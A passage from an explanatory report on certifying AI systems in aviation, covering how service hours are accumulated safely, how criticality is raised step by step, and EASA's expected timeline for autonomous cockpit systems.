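The ethical objection to service evidence is that passengers are exposed to the system while engineers are still finding out how reliable it is. If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour and each failure is major, the first 300,000 hours will include about three failures that could injure someone. Engineers might have fitted the system even if they had known the rate beforehand, but they would not have been using passenger flights to measure it.

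The authorities' approach is to start where failures do little harm and raise the criticality in steps. The FAA also recommends using experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights to gain early experience, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. These flights put fewer people at risk, but a drone's camera may record from different heights and angles, and an error rate from one kind of flight does not automatically apply to another.

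A stronger version of this answer is to use the same model in a less critical role first. The sign classifier from the Technical University of Munich could use one network for both announcements and emergency stops, so a fleet could first record 300,000 hours using it only for announcements. That record would support a limit of 10⁻⁵ on the network's dangerous mistakes before anyone connected it to the brakes. Engineers would still have to test the brakes and the crew's reactions separately.

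Each step up in severity needs a hundred times as many failure-free hours as the last, and the model has to stay unchanged throughout.

Rushby and colleagues' bootstrapping argument helps little here because it starts from a strong belief that the program has no relevant faults. Assessors can't hold that belief about a camera model that has already made mistakes in testing.

EASA also appears to expect slow progress on autonomy. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the agency expects no approvals before 2035 of Level 2 systems, or of Level 3 systems that a person can override. It is already preparing guidance for them. In a statement quoted in AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency said that in some future operations the human user may be remote or "not present during the operation". Collins, Embraer and Daedalean all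 rely on a pilot in the cockpit to judge the model's advice, so a system without a pilot on board would need its monitor and backup to replace that judgement.
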